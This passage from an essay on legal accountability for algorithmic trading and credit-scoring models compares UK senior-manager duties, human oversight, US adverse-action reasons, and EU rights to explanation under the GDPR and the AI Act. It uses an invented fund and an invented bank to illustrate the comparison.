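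A second approach is to make Pellworth liable only if it tested, limited or supervised the model carelessly. This fits existing law and the way the SEC has brought its cases. Its weakness is that Pellworth holds nearly all the evidence. Once the trustees have shown a suspicious loss, a court could require Pellworth to prove that it was careful, and could assume it was careless if it kept no records.

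The third approach is to attribute the model's conduct to the firm, much as the law does with an employee's. Pellworth could then no longer blame its decision trees for the loss. But an employer usually has to pay only if the employee did something wrong, and decision trees can't be careless. A court would therefore have to ask whether the conduct would have been wrongful if a human trader had done it. That test works well for a pattern of fake orders, but much less well for the purchase of a shoemaker, since a human trader can lose money on such a purchase without doing anything wrong.

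These approaches suit different kinds of loss. Pellworth should always be responsible for what its model does, as if Pellworth had done it itself. For disappointing returns, it should have to pay only if it was careless. If Pellworth broke a numerical limit, or profited from conduct that would be unlawful for a human trader, it has a weak claim to keep the money, however careful it was.

### The person whose name is on the form

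Britain's senior managers regime also makes named managers answerable for breaches in their areas. Firms must give each manager a written statement of her responsibilities. Regulators can fine or ban a manager who did not take reasonable steps, but that does not by itself repay the trustees.

Regulators have declined to create a separate senior role for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects that several managers at one company could be responsible for the same tool, and that none of them could avoid responsibility by blaming the head of technology. In its example, a manager approves an AI tool that tested well, after advisers warn her that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the wait for customer decisions from a month to two days. It gives the same result as before in 95% of cases but fails badly in the other 5%. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager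 is not personally culpable, but considers the point arguable under the current rules.

The answer should probably depend on what she did about the 5%. It would be hard to see what more she could have done if she had arranged for someone to look for bad outcomes and correct them, but she could have done more if she learned of them from a newspaper.

In January 2026, a parliamentary committee requested guidance that would cover how much senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). The FCA's Mills Review, released that July, covers retail finance and describes five roles for people, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who watches it act within agreed limits. It concludes that "firms and individuals remain accountable for outcomes", as quoted in Slaughter and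 May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026), even where parts of a model's behaviour are outside their direct control. It also acknowledges that accountability may become harder to show as people move towards the observer's role.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed in October with examples of good and poor practice. Rundle (2026) says in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that it did little to clarify what the regulator expects. The UK government wants to halve the regulatory burden of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime while keeping individual accountability "robust" (*Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*).

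### Doubts about the human in the loop

Firms often try to show control by having a person approve an AI system's outputs, but officials have begun to doubt that this is enough. In May 2026, Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, thought it more important to keep overall accountability. On this view, checking individual outputs does not adequately manage the risks of generative AI, and a firm must make someone responsible for the whole process, as it would have done before it used AI.

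In June the Financial Stability Board (2026) proposed 12 sound practices for financial firms that use AI. Its recommendations on human oversight reflect the limits of what people can review at scale, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Firms had made similar points at meetings with the Bank of England, where several participants said that concentrating on how a model turns inputs into outputs was no longer tenable (*Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026*, 2026). They may be right, but firms also save money when a regulator stops expecting them to understand their models.

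A person who approves hundreds of unexplained orders a day adds very little protection, but the firm can blame her after a loss because she signed off on them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because she is held responsible for a system she had little control over.

Making a manager responsible for the whole process settles who answers for the loss only if she has real power over that process. She needs to know what tests the model passed, what limits it trades under, who can change it and what would justify stopping it, but not why it chose a particular stock. She must also be able to stop it without asking someone whose bonus depends on it. A manager with that knowledge and authority can fairly take the blame if she doesn't use them.

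The documents for Aegon's income fund named a portfolio manager who did not make the investment decisions. Aegon kept his name in the documents against his wishes.

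## Why must a lender give reasons when a fund need not?

Even a manager who accepts full responsibility for a model doesn't have to tell the nurse why it sold a share. A bank that used the same kind of model to refuse her a loan would have to tell her why. American lenders have had this duty since the 1970s, and European law now gives people a similar right for many automated decisions.

### What counts as a reason in America

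The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and a federal rule, Regulation B, supplies the details. A lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the rule, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*, citing "internal standards" or a failing score isn't enough.

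The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on the rule, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. If a scoring model rejects an application before any employee looks at it, the reasons must come from the model, so an employee can't make up a more sensible one afterwards. The lender also can't leave out a principal factor because it looks odd. In the commentary's example, the lender must disclose that the age of the applicant's car was a reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

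But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The CFPB also thinks that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

American law therefore requires less than the word "reasons" suggests. Pellworth's ratio of prepaid expenses to unpaid bills would count as a reason under this standard, even though nobody at Pellworth knows why it predicts anything.

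### Do the circulars still stand?

Lenders that adopted machine learning asked whether they still had to give reasons when they couldn't follow their own models. The CFPB confirmed that they did in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). As the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises it, a lender can't use the complexity or opacity of its technology as an excuse. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB warned lenders against simply ticking the nearest reason on a sample form.

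The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), among 67 documents it withdrew that day. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime (America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*). The National Consumer Law Center (2025) points out that the CFPB did not dispute any of their conclusions, and advises consumers' lawyers on how to keep using the documents in court.

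Withdrawing the circulars did not change Regulation B, which they only interpreted. An appendix to the rule, in a version that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026, still states that ticking the closest factor on a form is not enough. A lender that gave no reasons because nobody understood its model would still break the rule, though the CFPB may be less likely to act against it.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

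The European Union's general data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Its preamble mentions an explanation of the decision, but the binding articles do not use that phrase. Some scholars concluded in 2017 that no right to an explanation existed, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts.

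The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided otherwise in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court had already held in *SCHUFA* that a score itself counts as the automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* explains. Dun & Bradstreet therefore owed CK the information, even though it was the operator that turned her down.

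Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that this information was untrue, because the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. The explanation she received seemed to describe a different result from the one that led to the refusal.

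An expert appointed in Vienna thought that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a list of scores it had calculated over the year surrounding hers. The Court of Justice held instead that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and clear enough. But a firm can't use the complexity of its calculations as a reason not to explain them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result.

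Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a firm making this claim must show the information to a regulator or judge, who then decides how much the applicant may see. It also held that Austria could not keep a law that generally denied people access when a trade secret was involved.

The ruling is strong on paper, but CK had already won in an Austrian court in October 2019 and was still trying to get that decision enforced more than five years later.

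### Article 86

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). A person has this right when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she considers those effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could apply when a loan officer reads a score before refusing a loan. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that credit scoring is high-risk, so the right covers it. The right doesn't cover Pellworth's trees.

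On its face, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act began to apply in general. In July 2026, the EU postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. But the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth chapter.

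The rules the EU postponed include those for classifying a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that nothing on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the list already names credit scoring, and that lawmakers would have named Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it. The applicant's reading seems somewhat better. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, also warns companies against assuming that everything was postponed.

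The question may not matter much for consumer loans, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that the new Consumer Credit Directive provides it. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, borrowers who are assessed automatically can ask for a clear explanation, speak to a person, give their view and request a review. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, but Spain missed that date, as Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported. A directive generally binds private lenders only through national law, so Spanish borrowers have to rely mainly on the GDPR for now.

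### One kind of model, two decisions

Suppose the nurse asks Tarnbrook, the invented bank, for a $10,000 loan to repair her roof. Tarnbrook scores applicants with 2,000 decision trees, much like Pellworth's, and requires 200 points. Software divides each score among four factors.

| Factor | The nurse | Applicants who just passed (average) | All applicants (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 30 | 60 | 65 |
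| Card balances | 50 | 70 | 95 |
| Recent credit applications | 40 | 45 | 55 |
| Age of car | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 165 | 205 | 250 |

The CFPB accepts more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. If Tarnbrook compares the nurse with applicants who barely passed, her biggest shortfall is her time in her job, at 30 points. If it compares her with all applicants, her biggest shortfall is her card balances, at 45 points. Tarnbrook could list either factor first in her letter, but she wouldn't learn from either one how much she has to change.

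The kind of explanation the European court suggested would be more useful. Tarnbrook could tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had owed $3,000 on her cards instead of $7,000. It can check this by rerunning the trees with the lower balance, so it doesn't have to trust the software that divided up her score. She could then pay off $4,000 and reapply, though Tarnbrook might have retrained the trees by then.

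On the same day, Pellworth follows its trees and sells the shoemaker's shares held for the nurse's pension scheme at a loss. Pellworth could also rerun its model, and might find that it would have kept the shares if the shoemaker's sales had grown by 9% instead of 5%. So even without understanding its strategy any better, Pellworth could probably give its clients much the same sort of explanation that a lender owes a borrower, but the law doesn't require it to.

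| Affected person or company | What they can demand |
|---|---|
| The nurse as an American borrower | The principal reasons for the refusal, plus her credit score and the main factors that lowered it, if Tarnbrook used one |
| The nurse as an EU borrower | An explanation of how Tarnbrook used her data, a person's involvement and a chance to contest the refusal |
| The trustees as Pellworth's clients | An honest account of the strategy and its material risks, plus any records and limits in their contract |
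| The nurse as a pension saver | General information about the scheme, but nothing from Pellworth about the sale |
| The shoemaker | Nothing |

Tarnbrook uses its trees to assess the nurse from her personal data, while Pellworth uses its trees to assess a shoemaker. The GDPR therefore doesn't help her with the sale, even if the sale costs her more than the refused loan does.

### Are lenders' reasons any good?

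There is little public evidence on how often lenders give accurate reasons, and the evidence that exists isn't very encouraging. CK apparently received a false account from a firm that specialises in credit assessment. Explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME often disagree, so two banks with identical models could send the same applicant different reasons.

Accurate reasons can also be useless. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that technical explanations often leave consumers with nothing they can act on. Some people learn only that a black box was involved, while others receive formulas and weights with no link to their own situation. In one of its examples, an applicant learns that she would have got the loan if she were 50 or younger. She can't change her age, but she could use the answer as evidence of age discrimination.

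The paper proposes that lenders justify a refusal by legal and social standards instead of only describing the model. Tarnbrook might have to show, for example, that people who have recently changed jobs miss more payments, and that it is fair to count this against them. That is a better standard, and a bank with good records could meet the factual part even without a theory. But the paper bases its case on legal analysis and experience of building such systems, and does not measure whether borrowers would do better.

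### Do the differences between borrowers and investors justify the rule?

Investors choose their managers. The trustees could question Pellworth before hiring it and could have said no, whereas CK had no say in who scored her. This is a fair argument about the trustees, but the nurse never chose Pellworth either. Britain began requiring employers to enrol most workers in a pension automatically in 2012, and most of those workers stay in the default fund. Those who opt out usually lose their employer's contributions. Unlike a loan applicant, the nurse does have trustees with a legal duty to look after her interests, but how much they protect her depends on how well they check Pellworth.

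Investors can also leave a fund, but borrowers can try another bank, so the difference is limited. Other banks may refuse a borrower too if they buy scores from the same agency. A saver who leaves a fund avoids its future losses but does not recover past ones, and a hedge fund may make her trustees wait a year for their money.

A better argument is that lenders can discriminate between applicants. Regulation B exists to make credit available to creditworthy people regardless of race, religion, sex and similar characteristics (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). A bad trade costs everyone in a fund the same percentage, so no investor loses a larger share because of her race. But separate clients of one firm can still get very different results, as Two Sigma's did.

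Preventing discrimination doesn't fully explain the lender's duty, however, because the American rules also cover businesses that apply for credit. If a bank refused Pellworth an overdraft, Pellworth could ask for the reasons. A single refusal letter is also a poor way to detect discrimination. An applicant who reads "length of residence" can't tell whether that factor excludes people of her ethnic group more often than others. A regulator would have to compare thousands of applicants to find out.

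A saver who loses a tenth of her pension cannot demand an explanation, although CK could over €10 a month, so calling the investor's harm merely financial also does little to explain the difference.

A stronger justification for the difference is that the trustees see Pellworth's returns every month, whereas nobody finds out whether the nurse Tarnbrook refused would have repaid. If Tarnbrook's trees wrongly reject every nurse on a short contract, the loans it does make could still perform well, and the bank would see no sign of the error. A stated reason is one of the few ways the applicant could notice it. But returns are a slow substitute for reasons, because it can take many years to tell a good fund from a lucky one.

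The borrower can also act on a reason, by paying down her cards or pointing out that one of the debts belongs to someone else. The nurse can't improve the shoemaker's sales, and she knows nothing about the company that Pellworth doesn't. This argument fails when a lender cites something the borrower can't change, or describes a factor too vaguely for her to tell what to change.

The arguments about results and about what a person can do together justify giving a borrower reasons for a refusal without giving an investor reasons for every trade, but not telling the nurse nothing about the strategy. If her employer enrolled her by default, she didn't choose the fund, would lose money by leaving the scheme, and can't judge the manager from a few years of returns. Her scheme could at least pass on a frank description of the model and its limits, and tell her how to switch funds without losing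 her employer's contributions.
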